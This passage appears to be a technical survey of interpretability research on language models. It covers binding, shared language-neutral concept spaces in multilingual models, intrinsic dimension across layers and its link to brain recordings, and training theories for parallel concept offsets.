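In some sentences, one word has to carry two bindings. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", "food" is both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. Bogdan and Lindsey asked several models who prepares or consumes what. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were often wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can hold its own binding.

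A model that stores only one of the two bindings on each word will average 75 per cent on this task, because it answers half the questions correctly and guesses the other half (0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75), so even that score is not evidence that a model can do the task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that such models may have more sophisticated ways of binding, but they could observe only these models' answers, not their activations.

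## Language identity and meaning in multilingual models

A binding label marks which pair a word belongs to, and language models approximately add it to the word's content. A multilingual model could treat language in the same way, so that the activation for the French word "chat" would be a vector for the meaning "cat" plus a vector for French.

### Cat, dog, chat and chien

In the four-point formula, let s be the meaning (cat or dog) and c the language (English or French). If the interaction term is zero, the language offset is the same for every word:

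chat − cat = chien − dog

If the offset between any two languages is the same for every word (chien − dog = chat − cat), then the offset between any two meanings is the same in every language (chien − chat = dog − cat), because the second equation is the first with its terms rearranged.

An interaction term could hold, for example, an association that "chat" has in French texts and "cat" lacks in English ones.

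### Language means in multilingual encoders

Researchers first studied this in encoders, models that read a whole text at once and compute a vector for each token. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) hypothesized that a sentence's vector has one component for its language, similar for all sentences in that language, and another for its meaning. The mean over many sentences in a language, called the language centroid, estimates the language component, and subtracting it should leave the meaning. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) explains that function words such as "the" and "of" dominate the mean because they are frequent in every text, while the topics of the sentences vary and average out. The subtraction also removes any topic that is more common in one language's sample, so the samples should cover similar topics.

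In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) tested to what extent the activations for different languages differ only in their means. They used XLM-R, an encoder trained to fill in missing tokens in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they took about 262,000 activations per layer and computed the mean and the directions of greatest variation, which defined the language's subspace. The subspaces had a median of 335 dimensions out of 768.

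Chang and colleagues found that projecting a language's activations onto its own subspace made the model's predictions only slightly worse, while projecting them onto another language's subspace made them much worse. But when they shifted the other subspace to pass through the first language's mean, projecting in the middle layers made predictions only moderately worse. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages' centred subspaces was no larger than the effect of rotating a subspace by five degrees.

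A factorized code would produce this similarity, but the similarity doesn't prove that the code is factorized. Suppose "cat" and "dog" differ along axis 1 in English and axis 2 in French, while "sun" and "moon" differ along axis 2 in English and axis 1 in French. Both languages would spread their words equally along the two axes, but neither pair would have the same offset in English as in French.

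Chang and colleagues also moved activations from one language to another. They added the difference between the two languages' means and set every coordinate outside the target language's subspace to that language's mean. The share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary rose from 10 to 47 per cent, and the share in the original language's vocabulary fell from 75 to 21 per cent. This shows that the means affect which vocabulary the model uses. The researchers didn't check whether the predicted tokens were correct translations, so the result doesn't show that the meaning survived.

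The axes that best separated the languages grouped them loosely by family, and the grouping changed little between layers 5 and 9. Other axes encoded a token's position or part of speech in the same way across languages.

### English words in the middle layers

Most current language models are decoders, which write text one token at a time. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, a decoder whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. It used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding vectors as if it were the final one. This gives a probability for every possible next token at every layer.

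In their main task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur". Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, so they could read off the probabilities of the Chinese word and of "flower" directly. The results for the 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters fall into three phases:

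| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Language with the higher probability | Alignment with the unembedding vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

A uniform guess among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens has an uncertainty of about 15 bits, so the logit lens decodes almost nothing in the first half of the network. The last column compares how closely an activation aligns with the unembedding vectors to how closely those vectors align with each other. This value is low in the layers where English is the most probable language, so most of the activation in those layers points in directions that the lens can't detect.

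Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model first translates into English.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Let the first coordinate represent the concept "flower" and the second the language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The unembedding vectors are (2, −1) for the English word and (1, 1) for the Chinese word. An activation of (3, 0) contains the concept but no language. The English word scores 6 and the Chinese word 3, only because the English word has the larger concept component. The logit lens therefore makes the English word about 20 times as probable as the Chinese one. When later layers add (0, 2) for Chinese, the scores become 4 and 5, and the Chinese word becomes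 more probable.

### Copying the concept and the language separately

The logit lens only observes activations. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, changed them by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Their source prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and their target prompt asked for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation of the last token at one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts:

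| Layer of the copied activation | Model's answer to the target prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

By layer 12, the last token's activation evidently contains the output language but not yet the concept. The patched run therefore still retrieves "lemon" from its own prompt but writes it in Italian. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall that found the opposite order.

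They then copied activations at the word to be translated. Copying the activations for "book" from the German prompt made the model answer with the Chinese word for book, so the concept changed while the output language stayed the same. A model could still do this with a separate translation mechanism for each pair of languages.

To test that possibility, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages. They reasoned that the average would be an unusable mixture if concept and language were entangled. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise it. Averaging over languages also helped in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual. Llama 2 7B could also write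 a definition from the averaged activation, about as well as, or better than, when it was asked directly.

This is strong evidence for a shared component of meaning, but weak evidence that the interaction term is small. Averaging a word's vectors over languages largely cancels the interaction terms, even when they are large. For example, suppose "cat" is (1, 1, 3), "chat" is (1, −1, −3), "dog" is (−1, 1, −3) and "chien" is (−1, −1, 3). The averages for the two meanings are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), which are easy to tell apart. But the offsets from French to English are (0, 2, 6) for cat and (0, 2, −6) for dog, with a cosine of −0.8. Averaging might even improve results because it removes interaction terms that interfere with translation.

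### Shared features in Claude

Anthropic found features that are shared across English, French and Chinese. A feature here is a learned direction that responds to a recognizable kind of input. In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each language. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three computations.

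They then changed one part of the computation at a time. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" made the model give a synonym, and replacing "small" with "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot". In both cases the answer stayed in the language of the original prompt, although the new features came from an English prompt. Replacing the features that detect the language changed only the language of the answer. So the operation, the word and the language could each vary independently, as in a factorized code with three attributes. However, the synonym swap needed features at six times their normal strength, far outside the range the model produces.

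English still had an advantage. The multilingual features for "large" often raised the probability of the English word directly, while other languages relied more on language-specific features. A model can therefore share concepts across languages and still favor English, as Wendler and colleagues proposed.

### A shared concept space or an English pivot

In the pivot account, a model converts "fleur" into its internal version of the English word "flower", works with that, and translates the result. In the shared-space account, the middle layers represent a meaning that belongs to no language. Both predict that the logit lens will decode English words in an English-dominated model, so other evidence has to separate them:

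1. If English is the pivot, activations for French text should resemble those for English text, even when the measurement doesn't use output vectors.
2. A shared space should also form in a model trained without English.
3. With an English pivot, concept vectors taken from English prompts should work at least as well as those from any other language.
4. A pivot through English words should import English ambiguities. French "banque" and "rive" can both become "bank", so a model that passes through that word should confuse them when translating into German.

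Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, addressed the first point by applying three probes to the same activations in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, the tuned lens (which first applies a learned linear map to the activation), and a method that compares each activation with a cloud of activations fitted to each language. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two, which favoured the languages of the task. In Llama-3.1, for instance, the logit lens still gave English a large share of the probability at layers where the activations were already closer to the clouds for the task's languages.

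The results also varied between models. With the cloud method, activations in Llama-2 drifted partly towards English and partly towards other languages. In Aya-23, they moved towards English temporarily. In Apertus-8B, which had more balanced multilingual training, they drifted almost only towards languages other than English. Instruction tuning made little difference.

This weakens the simple pivot account, but none of the probes can settle the question. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may hide an English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues didn't use it. The cloud method learns from the language of the input, which may bias it toward that language. All three methods also divide the probability among a list of languages, so a language-neutral concept can only show up as a mixture. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth to show which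 probe is right.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and measured how evenly each feature was active across the languages. This evenness rose to a peak in layers 5 and 6 and then fell, as it did in a model trained with English. A shared space can therefore form without English. The paper calls the comparison model English-dominant but lists its English share as only 20 per cent, so the experiment shows little about the effect of a large excess of English.

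Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the third point in *When Meanings Meet*. They repeated the patching method of Dumas and colleagues on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages, using 398 nouns with human translations. When the model had to answer in Chinese or Russian, vectors averaged over pairs of languages other than English worked as well as or better than vectors from English. The pivot account could explain equal performance, since every vector might already have been converted to English, but it doesn't explain why the English vectors sometimes did worse.

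Together, these results suggest that multilingual models use a shared space with a bias towards English, especially at the output and in models trained mostly on English. The evidence that they actually use English words as an intermediate step comes mainly from the logit lens.

### Languages with little training data

Körner and colleagues also compared languages by their share of EuroLLM's training data. English made up between a third and a half, French and Spanish about 6 per cent each, Russian and Polish 2 to 3 per cent, and Estonian and Finnish about 1 per cent. Ordinary translation was better for languages with larger shares, and it mostly failed for Swahili and Welsh, which were not in the data. Cantonese was also missing, but the model translated it well, probably because it resembles Mandarin.

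The input language mattered much less when the researchers patched in an averaged concept, because the model no longer had to extract the concept from the input word. The output language still mattered, with patching improving translation most for English, less for Chinese and least for Russian. A model may therefore handle a language with little data poorly both when it maps words into the shared space and when it maps concepts back into words, even though the concepts themselves can be available in the middle layers.

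The errors support this. Native speakers who judged the model's answers after patching found more partly correct answers, such as "dress" for "skirt" or a word in the wrong grammatical form, than completely wrong ones. Wrong grammatical forms made up a larger share of the errors in Russian, which has many more word endings than English.

There is still little evidence for the smallest languages. Bayazit and colleagues excluded very low-resource languages from the 27 they studied, and Körner and colleagues could use only languages with human translations of the same word list.

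### Where language and meaning don't separate

The first layers can't fully factorize language and meaning, because "chat" starts from the same token embedding in French, where it means "cat", and in English. The last layers have to produce words of one language. Anthropic's researchers compared paragraphs with their translations and measured the features active in both versions as a share of those active in either. The overlap was largest in the middle of the model, and features near the input and output were highly language-specific.

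Differences in script also separate languages. In XLM-R, the early layers and the final layer grouped languages more by script, while the middle layers grouped them by family. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap between languages than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for pairs without a common alphabet, such as English and Chinese. This suggests that overlap across scripts increases with model size, though comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from that of training data.

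How a model splits words into tokens can also matter. When Llama-2 only had to repeat a word, the correct Chinese word became probable at the same time as its English equivalent or earlier, whereas in German, French and Russian the English word became probable first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words and 13 per cent of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced for words that have their own token.

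Körner and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent gains from averaging over languages come from choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, not from better translation. For example, French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" in an ordinary prompt, but patching in the average activation over several languages shifted the answer towards the expected "attorney", because the other languages don't share the French ambiguity. This effect may also explain some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found.

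A word and its translation can also have different associations. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models to test whether these associations spread between languages. Each bilingual model learned English and one of eight other languages. The study aligned the models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. The second language changed these positions. For example, "wedding dress" could be closer to red or to white depending on the second language.

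A shared meaning vector would have this effect. If texts in one language associate wedding dresses with red and texts in another with white, a purely factorized code has to use one compromise association for both languages. Representing each language's own association requires an interaction term. The experiment shows that the languages influence each other, but it measured only English concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between the languages the models preserve.

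Some words have no single-word equivalent in other languages. The German "Waldeinsamkeit" is the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods. Its German-to-English offset can't be measured because English has no matching word. A factorized code would still predict an English activation for it, which English could express only as a phrase. Dumas and colleagues mention it as a case they didn't study. They used simple concepts, mostly things that one can draw, and Körner and colleagues used only nouns, so the patching evidence comes from the words most likely to have the same meaning in every language.

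## Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

Multilingual models share the most between languages in their middle layers. These layers also stand out in their intrinsic dimension, which can be measured without labels, concepts or word pairs. The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate points on the possibly curved surface where they lie. In many language models it peaks partway through the network, and several researchers connect this peak with the processing of grammar and meaning.

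### Curved surfaces

A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two numbers specify any position on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. The circle of months lies in a plane, but its intrinsic dimension is 1.

The gap can be much larger. Consider the curve whose points have the coordinates

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 10t, sin 10t)

The single number t determines each point on the curve, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. But over one full cycle of t, the 20 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so principal component analysis finds 20 equally large components. The participation ratio, a common measure of linear dimension, is the square of the sum of the components' variances divided by the sum of their squares. It is 20 for this curve because the curve keeps bending into new directions.

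### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced an estimator called TwoNN, which uses only each point's two nearest neighbours:

1. For each of N points, find the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is always at least 1.
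3. Divide N by the sum of ln μ over all points.

The estimator works because the volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions grows as rᵈ. If the density of points is even around a point, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it is closer than r₂/x is the share of the volume within that distance, which is 1/xᵈ whatever the density. This is also the probability that μ is greater than x, so ln μ has an average of 1/d. If ln μ averages 0.05, the dimension is 20. The second neighbour is typically about 41 per cent further away than the first in two dimensions, but only about 3.5 per cent further in 20 dimensions.

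Facco and colleagues use the same distribution but fit a straight line to it, leaving out the 10 per cent of points with the largest ratios. On 2,500 points from a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, the estimate was 2.01. On a 20-dimensional test set with many isolated points, it was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without that 10 per cent.

The estimate depends on scale, and therefore on the number of points. Facco and colleagues tested this on points from a plane with a little random noise in 20 further directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, the noise became a larger part of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant.

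A later estimator, GRIDE, keeps all the points and compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th. Increasing k gives an estimate at a larger scale, and researchers choose a k at which the estimate levels off. Both estimators use Euclidean distances, so a mean shared by all activations doesn't affect the estimate, but outlier dimensions can change it a lot.

### The peak in language models

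Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension at every layer of five models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three text collections (novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection for training language models). They split these into samples of 10,000 and recorded the activation at the last token of each sequence.

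The intrinsic dimension was in the tens in every model. It had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where the peak lasted from about layer 17 to 23. Every model also had a second peak near the end, which was usually smaller but in OLMo was as high as the first.

Cheng and colleagues then shuffled the words of each collection, which keeps their frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. The dimension stayed low in all layers. Shuffled text is more varied than ordinary text, since any word can follow any other, so the dimension should have increased if it reflected only the variety of the inputs. Untrained models had no peak either. As Pythia trained, the dimension increased in all layers and the peak became more pronounced.

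To find out what the peak layers contain, the researchers trained small nonlinear probes on each layer. Probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words became less accurate around the start of the peak. Probes for swapped neighbouring words, a randomly replaced noun or verb, and clauses in the wrong order reached or came close to their best accuracy within the peak.

Cheng and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify the sentiment of film reviews and to detect toxic comments. Accuracy levelled off within the peak and remained high in later layers. The peak therefore marks where this information first becomes readable, and later layers still contain it in fewer dimensions. They use "transfer to downstream tasks" to mean that the activations are useful for tasks other than predicting the next word. This differs from the transfer that cross-condition generalization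 measures, because the classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of text.

### Neighbours in different models

The peak layers of different models also resemble each other. To compare two sets of activations for the same texts, Cheng and colleagues found each text's nearest neighbour in the first set and then that neighbour's rank by distance from the text in the second. They multiplied the average rank by 2/N, where N is the number of texts. The result is near 0 if nearest neighbours in the first set are also close in the second, and near 1 if they are no closer there than random texts. With 10,000 texts, a value of 0.1 means that a text's nearest neighbour in the first set is on average its 500th nearest in the second.

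Values below 0.1 were concentrated where the peaks of two models overlapped. The relation was often one-sided, and neighbours in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted neighbours in other models better than the reverse. Low values also occurred outside the peaks, so a high dimension isn't necessary for two models to agree. Around the peak, neighbours were very different from those in the first layer, which is consistent with the loss of information about specific words.

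Models with an earlier peak predicted text better. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the layer where the peak starts and surprisal (the error in predicting the next word) was 0.65 (p = 0.01). The correlation between the peak's height and surprisal was −0.46, but it was not significant (p = 0.09). Each model's peak starts at nearly the same layer in all three collections, so the 15 combinations contain little more than five independent cases. The five models also differ in design and training data, so these correlations can't establish that an early peak improves prediction.

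### Peak or valley

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached a different conclusion about where meaning appears. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, they measured intrinsic dimension in transformers trained on proteins and on images. In the protein models, the dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at 20, 25 and 32 for the small, medium and large model. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 in all three and rose again in the last layers. In the image models, it peaked at 25 to 32 and dropped to about 22, then rose to a second, lower peak in the two larger models.

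Valeriani and colleagues found that semantic content was greatest in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak. They measured it as the share of an item's nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class, such as the same protein family. In language models, however, Cheng and colleagues found that probes for meaning already did well during the peak. They suggest that the difference may be partly due to methods, because Valeriani and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens and judged meaning by nearest neighbours.

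A small calculation shows how the second difference could matter. Suppose two classes lie 4 units apart along one direction, and the activations in each class scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear probe for the class is right 97.7 per cent of the time, however many other directions there are, but nearest neighbours depend on all the directions. The table gives the average squared distance between two points.

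| Dimensions | Points in the same class | Points in different classes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 28 |
| 32 | 64 | 80 |

In six dimensions, a point's neighbours will mostly belong to its own class, but in 32 dimensions, variation in the other directions hides much of the same gap between classes. A network could therefore make the class readable during the peak in intrinsic dimension, then remove other variation so that class dominates the distances between activations. Both findings would then be correct, but the studies also cover different kinds of data, so this explanation is untested.

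Intrinsic dimension also changes differently during training in the two models. In a protein model with 650 million parameters, the early peak formed first, and the dimension of the middle layers then dropped substantially between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. In Pythia, the dimension of every layer rose.

### Questions, examples and sentence types

These profiles come from running text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) instead studied multiple-choice questions in 28 open models. The dimension rose and fell in the output of the feed-forward networks, but changed more smoothly in the residual stream, where the earlier studies found peaks. The logit lens often began to give the right answer around the feed-forward peak or just after it. This pattern was clearest on questions about cause and effect, while the profile was flatter on science and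 mathematics questions.

The dimension of the last layer's feed-forward output fell as more worked examples were added to the prompt. The format may explain part of this drop. A multiple-choice prompt ends just before a single letter, so the last activation has only a few possible answers to distinguish, whereas ordinary text can continue in thousands of ways. On arithmetic problems, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise just after the dimension reached a low point rather than a peak. Joshi and colleagues describe the link between dimension and accuracy as correlational, and they found that the last layer's dimension was a poor predictor of which models answer correctly.

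Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, first confirmed the peak on running text in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used TwoNN, so the peak doesn't depend on GRIDE. They then compared pairs of sentence types that use almost the same words:

| Simpler type | More complex type | Where the complex type has the higher dimension |
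|---|---|---|
| The tutor is writing **and** the banker is listening | The tutor is writing **that** the banker is listening | From about the peak onwards |
| The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting | Mainly before the peak |
| The mother of the infant who lost their first tooth stayed close | The playmate of the infant who lost their first tooth stayed close | Slightly, in most layers |

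In the last pair, either the playmate or the infant could have lost the tooth, but the mother almost certainly didn't. The first difference was strong for sentences with four clauses and weak or absent for those with two.

After the peak, the second contrast disappeared or reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured the last token, and the simpler sentence in that pair ends in a nested clause, "that were waiting". The profile thus depends on the token measured as well as on the sentence. It also depends on length. The maximum dimension was highest for 100-word sequences, lower for 18-word sentences and lower still for shorter ones, so values from different sets of text are hard to compare.

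The researchers also skipped one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. In four of the six models, skipping a layer within the peak clearly changed more predictions for the sentences with several clauses. The peak layers therefore affect the output for these sentences, but skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dimension.

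### The match with brain recordings

Linear maps from a language model's activations can predict a listener's brain activity, most accurately from the middle layers. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tested whether intrinsic dimension explains this. They used recordings from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains (fMRI), and from nine others who heard one half-hour podcast while electrodes recorded directly from their brains (ECoG). They compared the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension to the layers that best predicted each kind of recording.

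| Model | Number of layers | Highest dimension | Best for fMRI | Best for ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| WavLM-large (speech) | 24 | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| Whisper-large (speech) | 32 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

Intrinsic dimension peaks between 33 and 75 per cent of the way through the language models, and always later in OPT than in Pythia. Across the layers of the six language models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and how well a layer predicts brain activity was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. For the three speech models, it was only 0.40 and 0.29. One of these, a smaller version of WavLM, showed no significant relationship, which Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello attribute to the model's similarity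 to the auditory cortex, which processes the sound itself.

In all six language models, the last layer was best at predicting the next word, but an earlier layer was best at predicting brain activity. This is evidence against the idea that models resemble brains mainly because both predict upcoming words. During the training of Pythia-6.9B, intrinsic dimension and the match with fMRI also grew together (a correlation of 0.96 across layers and checkpoints). But many properties of a network improve during training, so the cause can't be inferred from this correlation.

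The researchers also generated random features of the same words, which have a high dimension but contain nothing learned about language. As the dimension of these features increased, the correlation between predicted and measured fMRI signals levelled off at about 0.04, while model layers with a lower dimension reached more than 0.1. A high dimension alone is therefore not enough for activations to predict brain responses well.

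In the other experiment, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello fine-tuned a layer of the smaller WavLM model to predict fMRI signals. This raised the layer's dimension and made the meaning of the spoken words easier to decode. But when they fine-tuned the same layer to match Llama-3-8B's activations, the fMRI predictions and the decoding of meaning both improved without any rise in dimension. They conclude that high dimension is probably a by-product of learning rich features, and the second result supports that view.

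The pattern across layers also depends on the measure of dimension. In Pythia-6.9B, the participation ratio generally increased from layer to layer, while the intrinsic dimension rose and then fell. The participation ratio's correlation with fMRI prediction in one listener was −0.05. Later layers may spread the variance more evenly over linear directions, or curve the surface into more linear directions, even as the number of local coordinates falls.

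### Two meanings of abstract and of dimension

Cheng and colleagues call the peak in intrinsic dimension a high-dimensional abstraction phase. Neuroscientists often call abstract codes low-dimensional, as Zeng and Wang do for the human hippocampus, but they mean something different by both "abstract" and "dimensional".

A language model layer is called "abstract" when probes can read grammar and meaning from it but have more trouble reading the exact words. Its dimension is the number of ways in which the activations of thousands of texts vary locally. Brain recordings are called "abstract" when a direction learned in some task conditions works in others. Their low dimension describes the averages of a few conditions, such as eight averages at the corners of a three-dimensional box. Eight points can span at most seven linear dimensions, so the dimension of these averages can't be compared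 with an intrinsic dimension of 30 for running text.

A perfectly factorized code can have a high intrinsic dimension. If 20 attributes vary continuously and independently, and each adds its own vector to the activation, the intrinsic dimension is 20. If we then sort the activations into eight conditions by whether each of three attributes is high or low, the condition averages are the corners of a box, and the offset between low and high for each attribute is the same whatever the values of the other two.

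A fully mixed code can have a low intrinsic dimension. On the curve with 20 coordinates described above, 21 equally spaced points are all the same distance from each other. If the averages of eight conditions fall on any eight of these points, the offsets between pairs with no point in common are at right angles, and a linear probe can separate the conditions in every possible way.

| Code | Intrinsic dimension | Parallelism score | Balanced dichotomies a linear probe can separate exactly |
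|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 20 independent attributes | 20 | 1 for each attribute | 7 of 35 |
| Points on the curve | 1 | 0 | 35 of 35 |

The peak in intrinsic dimension is therefore not evidence for large interaction terms, and it doesn't show that concept directions are reusable. It also can't replace measuring shattering dimensionality.

The two kinds of measure may also change at different depths. In Zeng and Wang's reversal task, the offsets between the two hidden contexts were most parallel in the top third of the layers, but in most of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the main peak in intrinsic dimension had ended before those layers. These results come from different texts and largely different models, so comparing them properly would require measuring both on the same activations.

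## When parallel structure appears during training

Word2vec learns co-occurrence patterns one after another, and offsets can be most parallel before it learns the weaker interaction patterns. Language models learn from next-token prediction through many nonlinear layers, so the word2vec equations don't cover them. Two theories address the more general case. One predicts that a concept's offsets become exactly parallel if training goes on long enough, and the other predicts that they usually settle at a cosine below 1.

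### Next-token prediction with hidden concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a list of binary concepts underlies both a text and its next word. Each combination of concept values is a different word. The text so far fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word is "king" or "queen". The probability of each depends only on the fixed concepts. The context's vector and the word vectors u determine these probabilities, as in a language model's last layer.

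The simpler half of the argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. It applies the constant-ratio argument for word embeddings to whole contexts instead of context words. If the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal those of "woman" over "man" in every such context, the two offsets can differ only in directions orthogonal to all the context vectors. This condition holds if the concepts are independent, but in real text the odds that a person is a woman differ between monarchs and nurses.

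The other half concerns contexts that fix the gender. If the text has established that the person is female, "king" should have a probability of zero. The softmax can only approach zero as the gap between the scores of "queen" and "king" grows, so training keeps lengthening the offset u(queen) − u(king). This offset works like the weights of a linear classifier that separates female contexts from male ones. Gradient descent on such a problem is known to turn the weights towards the direction with the widest margin, whatever their starting values. The offset from "man" to "woman" has to separate the same contexts, so it turns towards the same direction.

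Suppose the context vectors are (2, 1) for female and (−2, 1) for male, and two offsets start at (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.5), so their cosine is −0.92. Increasing the first coordinate helps in both contexts, while a nonzero second coordinate helps in one and hurts in the other. Gradient descent therefore increases the first coordinate and shrinks the second. When the first coordinate reaches 2, the offsets are (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2), and their cosine is 0.98.

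Jiang and colleagues prove this only for a simplified part of the training problem, with one concept, two contexts and fixed context vectors. A further theorem covers the case where the context vectors also train, but assumes all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths. Real text also rarely rules a word out completely, and many combinations of concepts have no word.

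Their simulations suggest that the result doesn't depend on all of these assumptions. They trained small models on three to seven concepts with randomly generated dependencies, and the average cosine between a concept's word offsets was between 0.972 and 0.997. Since the concepts depended on each other, the constant log-odds argument alone can't explain these values.

The evidence from LLaMA-2-7B is weaker. The average offset between a sentence and its translation aligned better with word offsets for matching concepts than with those for unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The comparison also used averages, so it doesn't show how parallel the individual offsets are.

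### A cosine that rises and then falls

Yang and colleagues ask why offsets in trained networks are usually only partly parallel. They start with a linear network with one hidden layer, trained to map inputs to targets by minimizing squared error. Both inputs and targets depend on two binary attributes, s and c. The four-point formula therefore applies separately to the inputs, hidden activations and targets, each with its own concept vector a and interaction term d.

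Let ν be the ratio of their squared lengths, |d|²/|a|². The cosine between the two s-offsets, which Yang and colleagues call α, is then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

This is the formula from the first section in a different form. With |a| = 2 and |d| = 1, ν is 0.25 and α is 0.6.

In the hidden layer, a and d grow independently of each other. Let λ be the squared length of either one, and let p be its squared length in the inputs times its squared length in the targets. With suitable units,

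dλ/dt = 2pλ / (1 + λ)²

While λ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2p. Once it is large, growth slows to about 2p/λ, and λ approaches 2√(pt). The ratio of the interaction to the concept therefore approaches the square root of the ratio of their p values, which is √(νₓν_y), with νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the targets. The final cosine is

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

If both ratios are 0.25, the final value is 0.6. If either ratio is zero, the final value is 1. For instance, ν_y is zero when the network only has to output separate labels for s and c. The two theories agree in this case.

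The value does not rise steadily to its final level. In the following example, both ratios are 0.25, the concept has a squared length of 1 in both the inputs and the targets, and both hidden vectors start with a squared length of 0.001.

| Training time | Cosine between the two s-offsets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0.60 |

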